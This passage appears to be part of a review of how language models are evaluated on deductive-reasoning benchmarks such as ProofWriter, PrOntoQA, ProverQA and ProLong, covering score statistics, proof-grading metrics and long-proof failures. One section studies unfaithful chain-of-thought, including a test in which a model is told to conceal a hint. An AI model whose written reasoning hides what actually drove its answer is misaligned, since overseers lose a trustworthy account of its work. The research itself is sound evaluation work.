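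The curriculum study shows how much a paired test can help. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.8% with the curriculum and 41.4% without it. The margin of error on each score is almost seven points, so the intervals overlap heavily. But an exact McNemar test, which pairs the two models' results on each question, found the difference significant. The scores differ by nine correct answers out of 203, and the test can give that result only if there were at most 17 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

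Very small differences remain undetectable, because significance at the 5% level requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. On 200 PrOntoQA questions, two models that both score above 97.5% can't differ significantly, because each makes fewer than six errors. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports the smallest effect it can reliably detect. It has 45 scenarios per comparison, so six disagreements in the same direction amount to a difference of 13 points.

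### What the interval leaves out

An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the choice of questions, and it treats them as independent even though many ProofWriter questions share a theory. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, found that treating related trials as groups made intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide. The effect on ProofWriter is probably smaller, especially when a sample has only a few questions per theory. Using one question from each theory would avoid the problem.

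Accuracy also varies with the choice and order of demonstrations. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five demonstrations in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The interval around each score is only about three points either way, so a paper that used one order would have reported a precise figure that was a poor guide to accuracy with the others.

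There are two good ways to handle this. One is to draw new demonstrations for every question, as Saparov and He did, so that the ordinary interval includes their effect. The other is to run the whole test several times with different sets of demonstrations. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* ran its film review tests 100 times but its ProverQA tests only five. For Llama-3.1-8B on the easy questions, where the standard deviation was 3.2 points, five runs leave a margin of about four points either side of the average, not counting any uncertainty about the questions.

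When a study trains a model, accuracy can also vary between training runs. The curriculum study tested Qwen3-1.7B at four stages of training. Its accuracy on open-world ProofWriter was 41.1%, 33.6%, 39.3% and finally 54.9%, each with a margin of error of less than two points. The final model scored 14.3 points higher than the model trained without a curriculum, but this gain is smaller than the 15.6-point rise between the last two stages. The study reports using only one training seed, so a second run might give a noticeably different gain.

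### A higher score without any proof training

Even a large, statistically significant gain may not come from better deduction. The curriculum study trained its model mainly on synthetic proofs, starting with ones where the model had to look only a few steps ahead. It compared the result with three controls:

- The base model is the same Qwen3-1.7B without any of this extra training.
- The instruction-only model trained for the same amount of computation on a general collection of instructions and answers, with none of the synthetic proofs.
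- The no-curriculum model trained on the same kinds of data for the same amount of computation, but got proofs of every difficulty from the start.

The table shows their accuracy on four tests. ParaRules consists of ProofWriter-style questions in more natural wording.

| Test | Chance | Base | Instruction-only | No curriculum | Curriculum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter, open-world | 33.3% | 40.3% | 47.8% | 40.6% | 54.9% |
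| ProofWriter, closed-world | about 50% | 52.7% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 67.9% |
| ParaRules | 33.3% | 43.8% | 57.1% | 50.4% | 55.1% |
| PrOntoQA | 50% | 53.1% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 57.1% |

On ParaRules, training on general instruction data alone raised accuracy from 43.8% to 57.1%, slightly above the curriculum model's 55.1%. If the study had reported only the base and curriculum models, the gain would have looked like a clear benefit of learning proofs.

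Answer extraction can't explain this, because the study compared label probabilities. The instruction data may have changed which label the model picks when the label probabilities are close, or made it better at handling naturally worded questions. It may also have included some reasoning exercises. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study's main comparison, between the curriculum and no-curriculum models, tests only whether the order of the training problems matters. The instruction-only model is a more useful baseline for judging whether training on proofs is better than other training. The apparent gain on open-world ProofWriter is 14.6 points over the base model but 7.1 over the instruction-only model. On PrOntoQA, instruction data didn't help, so the proofs are a more likely cause of the small improvement there.

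The instruction-only control may overstate how much instruction data contributed to the curriculum model's score, because such data made up 100% of the control's training examples but only 6% of the curriculum model's. But proof training did not help on every test. The final curriculum model scored below the instruction-only model on six of the study's 14 reasoning tests and below the untrained base model on four.

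### What a reported score must state

A reader needs the following details to interpret an accuracy figure or reproduce it:

- the dataset's version and subset, including the depths and, for ProofWriter, the open-world or closed-world convention
- the balance of labels, at each depth if accuracy is broken down that way, and the resulting chance level
- the full prompt, including any chat format and the model's reasoning setting
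- the number of demonstrations, how the researcher chose and ordered them, whether they include reasoning, and how much scores varied between draws
- the decoding method: whether the model always chose its most probable token or sampled at some temperature, how many responses it gave per question, how the researcher combined them, and the token limit with the share of responses cut off
- the exact extraction rule, the treatment of missing and double answers, and the share of readable responses, or else the method for comparing label probabilities
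- the number of questions, the interval and its formula, and, for a comparison on the same questions, the number that only one side got right

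## Checking the proof as well as the label

Researchers have to grade the written proofs as well as the labels to find out how many correct labels come with correct reasoning. Proof accuracy is the share of questions on which the proof counts as correct, and it depends heavily on the grading rule.

### How PrOntoQA marks a proof

Saparov and He's program runs PrOntoQA's grammar backwards to turn each sentence of a response into a logical formula. "Fae is a cat" becomes cat(fae), and "Cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)). The program then checks in order whether each formula follows from the premises and the steps it has already accepted. It also compares each step with the generator's reference proof.

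Every step gets a judgement on three points:

- Validity: a step is strictly valid if modus ponens is enough to derive it, since the reference proofs use no other rule. It is broadly valid if it combines two general statements into a third, such as "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid.
- Atomicity: a step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of a rule. Quoting a premise counts as a step of its own, so a model that uses a premise without quoting it has skipped something.
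- Utility: a step is misleading if it leads away from the reference proof, and correct if it doesn't.

Here are some steps that a model might write when it has to show that Fae is not herbivorous:

| Already written | Next step | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. | Fae is a carnivore. | strictly valid, atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore. Carnivores are mammals. | Fae is a mammal. | strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
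| Fae is a cat. | Fae is a carnivore. | strictly valid, non-atomic, correct |
| Fae is a cat. | Every cat is a mammal. | broadly valid, misleading |
| Fae is a carnivore. | Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid |

Saparov and He call a step like the one in the first row canonical.

### One flawed proof under four metrics

A proof counts as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. Steps off that path don't matter, so a correct proof can contain a detour or even an invalid step. Saparov and He defined four metrics, which differ in the steps they allow on the path. The following proof never states that cats are carnivores:

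```
Fae is a cat. Fae is a carnivore.
Carnivores are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous.
Label: True
```

| Metric | Steps allowed on the path | This proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| strict | canonical steps only | wrong |
| skip | canonical steps and strictly valid steps that skip something | correct |
| broad | canonical steps and broadly valid steps | wrong |
| valid | all strictly or broadly valid steps | correct |

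If the model had instead gone from "Fae is a cat" to "Every cat is not herbivorous" and then to the conclusion, the proof would have passed the broad metric.

### The case for trusting the label

In September 2022, Saparov and He ran 48 experiments with GPT-3 and InstructGPT models and compared label accuracy with all four kinds of proof accuracy. Label accuracy agreed poorly with the strict and broad metrics, better with skip, and best with valid, the most permissive of the four. They concluded that label accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning and that the strict metric may understate what a model can do.

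Their analysis of individual steps supports the same conclusion. On five-hop questions with invented concepts, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid. These figures add up to 101.5%, so at least one must be slightly off. In the failed proofs, the first step that departed from the canonical proof was usually valid but did not lead toward the conclusion.

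In one failed proof, InstructGPT had to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly climbed the hierarchy to "Alex is a dumpus", and one of the premises said that dumpuses are not hot. Instead of using that premise, it continued to vumpus and then numpus, where the hierarchy ends. It then invented the rule "Numpuses are jompuses", which took it back to the bottom, climbed to zumpus again and finished with "Alex is feisty. True". The correct label was False. The invented rule made the proof invalid, but the proof first went wrong at the step to vumpus, which was valid but led away from the answer. A model that gets lost like this never settles the query and can only guess the label, so label accuracy registers the failure about half the time.

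However, the close match between label accuracy and the valid metric is weaker evidence than it seems. In the pseudocode that Saparov and He published, the program accepts a sentence if it follows from the premises in any number of hops. The correct conclusion always does, because the generator built the question around it. A response that says only "Fae is not herbivorous. True" therefore counts as a correct proof under the valid metric, and under the skip metric too. So does this one:

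```
Fae is a cat. Each cat is a carnivore. Fae is a carnivore.
Carnivores are mammals. Fae is a mammal.
Mammals are not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous.
Label: True
```

The premises don't include a rule that mammals are not herbivorous, so the program rejects that sentence. But it accepts the next one, which follows from "Fae is a carnivore" and a premise missing from the response. InstructGPT did produce made-up rules of this kind. When asked whether Polly is angry, it missed the rule it needed and wrote in one sample that wumpuses are not angry, and in another that rompuses are not. Both made-up rules led to the wrong conclusion, but both proofs would have passed if the rules had led to the right one.

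The skip and valid metrics thus come close to checking whether the model wrote the right final sentence, which the label usually just restates. We would expect both to agree with label accuracy even if much of the reasoning were wrong. The strict metric is too harsh, because a proof fails if it omits one obvious premise. Finding out whether label accuracy reflects correct reasoning requires a check of whole proofs that is stricter than skip or valid.

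### How far guessing can separate labels from proofs

Some gap between label and proof accuracy is normal. Suppose that a model gets each hop right with probability p, that its errors are independent, and that one error ruins the proof. It then completes a share pʰ of proofs with h hops. If it guesses True or False on the rest, the earlier formula for guessing gives a label accuracy of

pʰ + (1 − pʰ)/2.

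With p at 95%, this gives:

| Hops | Complete proofs | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 86% | 93% |
| 5 | 77% | 89% |

At five hops, 23% of the proofs fail but only 11% of the labels are wrong, so about one in eight correct labels comes with a failed proof.

The formula also gives a rough test for published results. On balanced True/False questions, random guessing gives the right label for only about half of the questions where the proof fails. If label accuracy is higher than guessing would produce, either the model has a better way of choosing labels, or the marking rule rejects proofs that are mostly right.

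### Correct labels with wrong proofs

ProofWriter provides the most striking gap. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to write the label and the whole proof in one go. They trained it on questions of up to three hops and tested it on questions of up to five:

| Proof depth | Closed-world labels | Closed-world proofs | Open-world labels | Open-world proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99.2% | 93.4% | 99.8% | 94.5% |
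| 4 | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 27.4% | 93.7% | 35.1% |

In the open-world result at depth five, the model must have had some way to find labels besides proving statements and guessing. It got 93.7% of the labels right, but proving 35.1% of the statements and guessing the rest with 50% accuracy would give only about 68%.

This result doesn't apply directly to a model prompted with chain-of-thought. Tafjord and colleagues fine-tuned their model, and none of its training questions had a proof longer than three hops. The model also wrote the answer before the proof, so the written proof could not have helped it choose the label.

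Tafjord and colleagues also scored proofs harshly, giving credit only to a proof that exactly matched one of the reference proofs. They took this rule from Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020). That paper, *PROVER*, introduced an earlier model that selects facts and rules and links them into a proof.

The low score came mainly from the model's failure to extend its proofs beyond the length it was trained on, rather than from exact matching. The accuracy of its labels fell much less. When Tafjord and colleagues trained the same kind of model on questions of up to five hops, it got 91.4% of the five-hop open-world proofs right under the same rule. They also built an iterative version that derives one conclusion at a time and adds it to the premises. It got 86.4% of these proofs right, even though they trained it only on theories with questions of up to three hops.

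An average can hide this failure. The model trained to three hops had a proof accuracy of 90.2% across the whole open-world test set, but most of the questions had shallower proofs or no proof, and the model got credit for writing "None" when there was no proof. Proof accuracy is more informative when it is reported separately at each depth and covers only statements that can be proved or refuted.

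*LAMBADA* tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on ProofWriter with chain-of-thought demonstrations, leaving out the Unknown questions. The paper then took 50 questions that PaLM had labelled correctly, from the set with up to five hops, and checked the proofs by hand. Only 28% of the proofs were correct. In 48%, the main fault was a fact or rule that the model had made up, usually one that led straight to the right answer.

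The 28% comes from only 50 proofs, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 17% to 42%, but even 42% is low. If PaLM had guessed at random whenever it lacked a proof, and 28% of its correct labels had correct proofs, its label accuracy would have been about 58%. *LAMBADA* describes the actual accuracy as high and suggests that the model exploited shortcuts in the questions. Some of the wrong proofs may also have been partly right, with one invented fact replacing a step the model couldn't find.

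*LAMBADA* includes a second comparison in which label accuracy was a poor guide to proof quality. It compared demonstrations that reasoned backwards from the query with ones that reasoned forwards from the facts. Label accuracy was similar in both directions, and the backward version did better on the True/False questions, but its proofs were much worse.

### Process scores for newer models

In *LogiNumSynth*, Liu and colleagues scored both the answers and the reasoning of 29 models on problems that combine rules with arithmetic. They asked each model to summarize its steps at the end of its response. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then extracted the steps, and a program compared them with a reference solution. A response could get partial credit, and the scoring was meant to accept valid alternative routes. The table gives zero-shot results on 500 problems with hard logic and easy arithmetic:

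| Model | Process accuracy | Answer accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.0% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8% | 98.2% |
| GPT5-mini | 92.5% | 99.4% |

The answers are numbers, so lucky guesses can't explain gaps this large. Liu and colleagues found errors behind some of the correct answers. For example, when a rule takes the larger of two values, a model can miscalculate the smaller one without affecting the result. Other models applied the wrong rule or mixed up two names and still got the right number.

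But some of the gap comes from how the models wrote their summaries. On the easiest problems, three demonstrations raised Qwen3-1.7B's process accuracy from 13.0% to 31.5%, while its answer accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 80.6%. The model probably learned from the demonstrations how to present its steps. A low process score may therefore mean that a model left steps out of its summary, not that it reasoned badly.

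The two strongest models had much smaller gaps on these problems, which suggests that the 2022 results overstate this weakness in current reasoning models. The gaps widened again when Liu and colleagues made the problems much harder. GPT5-mini then got 54.8% of the answers right but had a process accuracy of only 23.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 got 38.5% right with a process accuracy of 12.3%.

Training that rewards only final answers doesn't prevent invalid steps. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) includes a hand check of ten responses from a model trained this way. Eight contained invalid deductions, one misread a premise and one was entirely correct. Ten responses are too few to estimate the error rate reliably.

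### Whether the proof shows how the model got its answer

A flawless proof may not show how the model reached its answer, because the model could settle on a label first and then write a valid proof for it. Written reasoning is called faithful if the answer depends on it in the way the text suggests.

Tafjord and colleagues tested whether their answer-first model would confirm the steps of its own proofs. They gave it each step as a separate question, asking whether the conclusion followed from the facts and rule in that step. For the model trained on up to three hops, 35.1% of its five-hop open-world proofs were correct, but only 16.4% were both correct and confirmed at every step. More than half of its correct proofs therefore contained at least one step that the model did not confirm when asked. For the model trained on up to five hops, the two figures were almost equal, at 91.4% and 90.8%.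 The iterative version avoids this problem because its proof is a record of the inferences it made.

Chain-of-thought puts the reasoning before the label, so the label can depend on the reasoning, but it doesn't always. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trains simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity to test whether its answer is determined before the reasoning. In the one reasoning model it tested, the probes predicted the final answer with some success, but changing the internal activity rarely changed the answer. The paper also argues that a model with a confident first guess may do better to return to it than to follow a mistake in its reasoning. This could explain some of the correct labels that follow faulty proofs, although the evidence for reasoning models is still limited.

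The best recent evidence from deduction tests comes from latent reasoning models, which replace written steps with internal vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) tested these models on PrOntoQA and on ProsQA, a similar synthetic benchmark. The models still reached their final answers when the latent reasoning was stopped early. The average probability of the final answer was close to 1 regardless of how many vectors the models had produced. On a set of maths problems, by contrast, the vectors contained useful information.

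*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found the same on ProsQA. The researchers trained GPT-2 in stages, replacing one more written step with a vector at each stage until no written steps were left. Removing the vectors from the finished model changed at most 1.0% of its predictions, and three newer small models gave the same result.

The results show that a model can answer questions like PrOntoQA's without using the intermediate steps its developers gave it. They don't show that a prompted model ignores its own chain-of-thought, because the models tested had trained on the benchmarks, where they may have learned shortcuts, and their vectors aren't written proofs.

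A model can also search without writing the search down. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* measures this by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right next step from the wrong ones. If a wrong path can be ruled out only after following it for ten steps, the lookahead is about ten. After training on gradually harder problems, Qwen3-0.6B chose the right next step 98% of the time on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Without the gradual increase in difficulty, it chose correctly about 45% of the time.

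InstructGPT lacked this ability when it went past the rule it needed about Alex. A model that has it could write a valid proof with no detours, but the proof wouldn't show how the model ruled out the alternatives. It would justify the answer without fully describing the computation behind it.

Correct answers don't show that the reasoning is faithful either, at least outside deduction. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning depended on the earlier steps that logically support it, and how much on other earlier steps. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, dependence on those other steps made up 18% to 26% of the total on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require combining facts. Across five models, this share was not consistently linked to whether the answer was right.

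They checked the measure by giving the model a hint. In one test, they told it that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. On one maths set, the share of unsupported dependence for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, as it should if the measure detects hidden influences. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for ProofWriter or PrOntoQA.

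*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers a simpler measure for logic problems. It finds the earliest step after which the model consistently predicts the correct label. If that step comes long before the end of the written proof, the model probably didn't need the remaining steps to choose the label.

### When the reasoning is free prose

PrOntoQA's parser works because the demonstrations teach the model to write in the generator's own sentence patterns. It marks any sentence it can't parse as incorrect. A current reasoning model with a zero-shot prompt might write something like this:

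```
Fae's a cat, so she must eat meat. She'd be a mammal too, but
that doesn't help. Going back, meat-eaters aren't herbivorous,
so the statement holds.
```

This reasoning is sound, but the grammar doesn't cover the pronouns, the paraphrase of "carnivore" or the abandoned line of reasoning. Proof accuracy from the original parser would be close to zero and wouldn't measure how well the model reasons.

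The simplest remedy is to ask for a stricter format. Current models handled the numbered steps in *Prove What You Can*, described earlier, well. However, a model may write these steps after it has finished reasoning, so they can be a tidied version of that reasoning.

A language model can also translate each sentence into logic for a solver to check. *VeriCoT* (2025) uses the solver Z3 to test whether each step follows from what the response has already established. The main risk is translation errors, since a bad translation can make a good step look invalid. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) therefore first checks whether the translated premises give the official label, and reports an error in the translation or the label if they don't. *SymDiag* (2026), which translates steps into Prolog, also separates translation errors from reasoning errors.

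A solver that checks only whether each step follows will accept a leap from the premises straight to the conclusion, as PrOntoQA's valid metric does. To catch such leaps on ProofWriter or PrOntoQA, a program could also count the rules each step needs and reject steps that need more than one or two.

Solvers can also detect useless steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) has a solver check whether each step is valid, whether it adds anything new and whether it contradicts what is known, and uses the results as training rewards. Novelty is easier to measure than PrOntoQA's utility because it needs no reference proof, but it is a weaker test. For example, "Fae is a mammal" is valid and new but doesn't help prove that Fae is not herbivorous.

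A language model can also judge the steps directly. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with criteria based on PrOntoQA's, and the judge was over 98% accurate on 200 steps that people had checked. But if a judge is right about each sentence 98% of the time, independently, it will make at least one mistake in about a fifth of five-hop PrOntoQA proofs, which have 11 sentences each.

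Errors can also spread, since a false claim can seem to support every step after it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) addresses this by estimating how likely each step is to follow from the earlier claims that were sound. This method suits free prose, where a yes-or-no verdict may depend on how one reads a sentence, but it gives a probability rather than a proof check.

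Whatever the method, researchers should report how many responses have each combination of label and proof result, instead of two separate averages. In the five-hop example with 95% reliability per hop, 77% of responses have a correct label and a complete proof, 11% have a correct label without a complete proof, and 11% have neither. A complete proof with the wrong label should almost never occur. If it does, the most likely cause is a bug in the program that extracts the labels or the one that checks the proofs.

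## How far a score carries over to longer proofs and other wording

Models that do well on the standard PrOntoQA and ProofWriter samples can still fail when proofs are longer or the English is more natural.

### Scores in 2026

The newest published scores on both benchmarks come from *Prove What You Can*, discussed earlier. On PrOntoQA with chain-of-thought, the top four of the paper's five models differ by at most one question out of 200, so the standard sample can no longer rank current models.

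Scores on ProofWriter still range from 72.9% to 96.0% across the same five models, but much of this spread comes from models that stop early and answer Uncertain.

These are mostly small or fast models. Nobody seems to have published scores for the strongest models of late 2026, probably because the two benchmarks have little left to measure.

PrOntoQA and ProofWriter remain useful for testing weaker models. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* tested five open models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Without demonstrations, they scored between 48.6% and 87.4% on five-hop PrOntoQA and between 37.1% and 75.0% on three-hop, open-world ProofWriter.

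### From five hops to 64

A model can score perfectly on short proofs and still fail many long ones. If it gets each hop right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 95% of five-hop proofs but only 53% of 64-hop proofs. Even a model that answers 200 out of 200 five-hop questions correctly could have a true accuracy of 98.1% on such questions. At the per-hop error rate this implies, it would complete about 78% of 64-hop proofs.

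The original PrOntoQA generator can't test long proofs because it starts each proof at a random point in a small hierarchy and would run out of concepts. In October 2026, *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* replaced this part of the program. For a proof of k hops, the new version builds a line of k + 1 concepts, and the proof runs from one end to the other. A 64-hop question needs 65 concepts, so the vocabulary grew to 624 names and 274 adjectives. The original code still writes the sentences and adds the distractor, and a separate solver checked every question's label and proof depth.

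The only published results on this set so far are the near-chance scores of Qwen3-1.7B given earlier, which are for direct answers and averaged over depths from 1 to 64. A full proof of a 64-hop question takes 129 sentences in PrOntoQA's style, so it isn't surprising that a small model did poorly without writing out the proof. A reasoning model might do much better.

### Why a long proof can need little search

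A proof's difficulty depends on lookahead, the measure of search mentioned in the previous section, as well as on the number of hops. Lookahead is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the correct next step, where each round follows every available rule one step further. The search can stop early if only one of the possible next steps could still lead to the goal.

In both questions below, Alex is a wumpus and the model has to prove that Alex is a jompus. Each arrow is a rule, so "wumpus → tumpus" means that every wumpus is a tumpus.

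```
Question A: eight hops, lookahead 1

wumpus → tumpus → numpus → dumpus → rompus
       → impus → yumpus → zumpus → JOMPUS

Question B: four hops, lookahead 4

         ┌→ tumpus → numpus → dumpus → JOMPUS
wumpus ──┤
         └→ rompus → impus → yumpus → zumpus
```

Question A has twice as many hops as question B, but the solver never has to choose between rules because only one applies at each step. In question B, the solver has to choose between tumpus and rompus at the first step, and the two paths look equally promising until the fourth round of search. After a correct first step, the solver has no more choices to make.

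PrOntoQA questions are much more like question A. The only alternative to moving up the hierarchy is a rule that gives a property, and no further rule applies to that property, so two rounds of search are always enough, however long the proof is. The 64-hop questions also use a single line of concepts, so they test whether a model can follow a long chain of steps, not whether it can search.

### The point where reasoning models failed

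In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the DeepRD test set to measure the effect of lookahead. They started from NLGraph, an older graph benchmark on which reasoning models seemed close to perfect. On its hard questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and o3-mini scored 99%. But those questions have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8, even though their graphs are large.

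DeepRD's problems have lookaheads from 2 to 800 and starting points with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. Each problem comes in two forms. The first lists a graph's connections as pairs of numbers, and the model must find a path between two points. The second states the connections as English rules, such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the model must give only the next step of a proof.

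On the graph version, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. On the English version, it dropped between lookaheads of about 16 and 32. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which aren't reasoning models, failed at smaller lookaheads.

Accuracy on the English version then levelled off at about 50% with two branches and 25% with four, which is what random guessing would give. Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested the full o3 model on a few problems with lookaheads of 300 and 512, and its next-step accuracy was close to chance too.

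The models rarely ran out of tokens, and they even tended to write less as the lookahead grew. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts on graphs where it had found no path. In 15 of them, it had missed a connection partway along and then continued consistently down the wrong branch.

This suggests that the models struggled with more than search. A problem with more lookahead also has more premises, so the model has to find each one in a longer, shuffled list. Accuracy also fell on very long unbranched chains, where the lookahead is always 1. When the premises of those chains came in proof order, all the models were nearly perfect. DeepRD therefore measures both search and retrieval.

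The exact position of the drop is also uncertain, because each combination of lookahead and branches has only ten problems. Five correct answers out of ten would give a 95% interval from 24% to 76%.

A neural network can learn to look further ahead, as the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did in the curriculum study. Its training problems came from a modified DeepRD generator, though, and progress slowed as training continued. The curve that fitted best was

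L = L_max (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k)),

where L is the lookahead reached, C is the amount of computation used in training, and L_max is a ceiling that the model approaches but never passes. C₀ and k set how quickly it gets there. The estimated ceiling was 324 for Qwen3-0.6B but only 82 for Pythia-1.4B, an older and larger model, so size isn't the only thing that matters. Pythia-1.4B spent about 42% of its training computation on getting from a lookahead of 70 to 75.

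### Newer models on long problems

Nobody seems to have rerun DeepRD on newer models, so we don't know how far the drop has moved. The closest recent evidence is ProLong, a benchmark of 2,400 questions from *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. The model must decide whether a statement is provable from a Prolog program, with proof depths from 0 to 22. Each kind of statement has only one rule for proving it, so the model never has to choose between rules.

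All eight reasoning models did well on shallow questions, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, staying highly accurate up to depth 16 before falling to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22.

A proof of depth 22 in ProLong is much harder than a 22-hop proof in PrOntoQA. Many ProLong rules have two or more conditions, and each condition needs its own proof, so the number of steps grows rapidly with depth. At depth 22, the typical program is 62,000 tokens long and probably contains thousands of rules and facts.

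A second experiment separated depth from length by asking questions of different depths about the same programs. The table shows the average accuracy of four open models:

| Depth | Original program length | Accuracy, original programs | Accuracy, programs of about 2,600 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 4 | about 350 tokens | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 10 | about 2,540 tokens | 69.8% | 68.3% |

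Answering a depth-0 question only requires checking whether a fact is in the program, but the longer program still lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. Greater depth lowered it by another 17 points at the same program length. A PrOntoQA-style test with very long proofs would mix these two effects, unless the questions with shorter proofs also had long lists of premises.

As the proofs got deeper, models more often answered that the statement was unprovable, much as they overuse Uncertain on ProofWriter. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro judged 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones to be unprovable, for an accuracy of 47%.

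GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at that depth, but it correctly named the missing fact in its reasoning summary for only 34 of them. GPT-5.5 itself did most of this marking, with a manual check of 10%. The smaller Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before they answered.

Reasoning models can sometimes follow long chains accurately. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested models on simple chains of links, such as A to B to C. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 was wrong less than 1% of the time, though its error rate rose slightly with chain length. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 could handle little more than one link, and Gemini 3 Flash was wrong up to about 22% of the time.

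All these results are for models working without tools. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to reconstruct a logical formula one term at a time. As the formula grew, the models became much worse at finding the next term, but not when they could write and run code. Code should also help with deduction from English premises, which this task didn't test, since a standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest ProLong programs in half a second.

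### Hand-written and paraphrased rules

The first evidence on wording came from models trained on template sentences. In 2020, Tafjord and colleagues tested ProofWriter models on Birds-Electricity, a set of questions based on hand-written rules about which birds can fly and whether simple circuits work. The model that wrote the label and the whole proof at once got 85.5% of the labels right, while the iterative model, which wrote proofs one step at a time, got 97.0%. Single steps probably transferred better because unfamiliar proofs from a new set of rules can be made up of familiar steps.

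ParaRules keeps the style of reasoning but replaces the template sentences with crowdworkers' paraphrases, so "Bob is big. Bob is rough." might become "Bob is a large man with a rough manner." Tafjord and colleagues trained on some of these paraphrases before testing on others, so their results show that a model can learn such wording, but not that it can handle the wording without training on it.

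More natural wording doesn't necessarily make questions harder. The curriculum-trained Qwen3-1.7B scored about 55% on both open-world ProofWriter and the more naturally worded ParaRules. But this is one small model that answered directly, and at this accuracy many of its correct answers were guesses.

### Whether other tests give the same ranking

FOLIO and ProverQA use more natural English than ProofWriter, and *Prove What You Can* ran the same five models on all four benchmarks. These are the chain-of-thought scores:

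| Model | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100% | 96.0% | 76.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.5% | 87.1% | 82.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 85.3% | 85.2% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.0% | 72.9% | 76.9% | 59.0% |

Of the five models compared, GPT-5 Nano ranks first on ProofWriter but last on FOLIO and tied for last on ProverQA. It answered five more questions correctly than Qwen 3.5 Flash on ProofWriter but 27 fewer on ProverQA. The rank correlation with ProofWriter, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical, is −0.3 for FOLIO and 0.2 for ProverQA. Five models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a ProofWriter score was clearly a poor guide to which of these models would do best on FOLIO or ProverQA.

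Proof length explains part of the drop on ProverQA, because the study used its hard questions, which need six to nine steps. When asked for a list of proof steps, the models answered Uncertain to 47.4% of the ProverQA questions whose correct answer was True or False, compared with 18.7% on ProofWriter. The steps in these unfinished proofs were mostly valid, but the proofs had only about half as many steps as successful ones. The two benchmarks differ in both wording and proof length, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

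Methods change places too. The study's own method, Hybrid Reasoning, asks a model for proof steps and has a solver check each one. If the model's answer is Uncertain, the solver then tries to finish the proof using the steps that passed. The table gives the average score of the five models with each method:

| Method | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 83.2% | 80.0% | 65.4% |
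| Chain-of-thought | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.0% |
| Logic-LM | 81.6% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Translation and solver | 97.2% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| Hybrid Reasoning | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.8% |

Of these methods, translating the whole problem for a solver scored highest on ProofWriter and lowest on FOLIO. Logic-LM scored lowest on ProofWriter but second highest on the other two benchmarks. The method with the best ProofWriter score would therefore have been a poor choice for problems in ordinary English.

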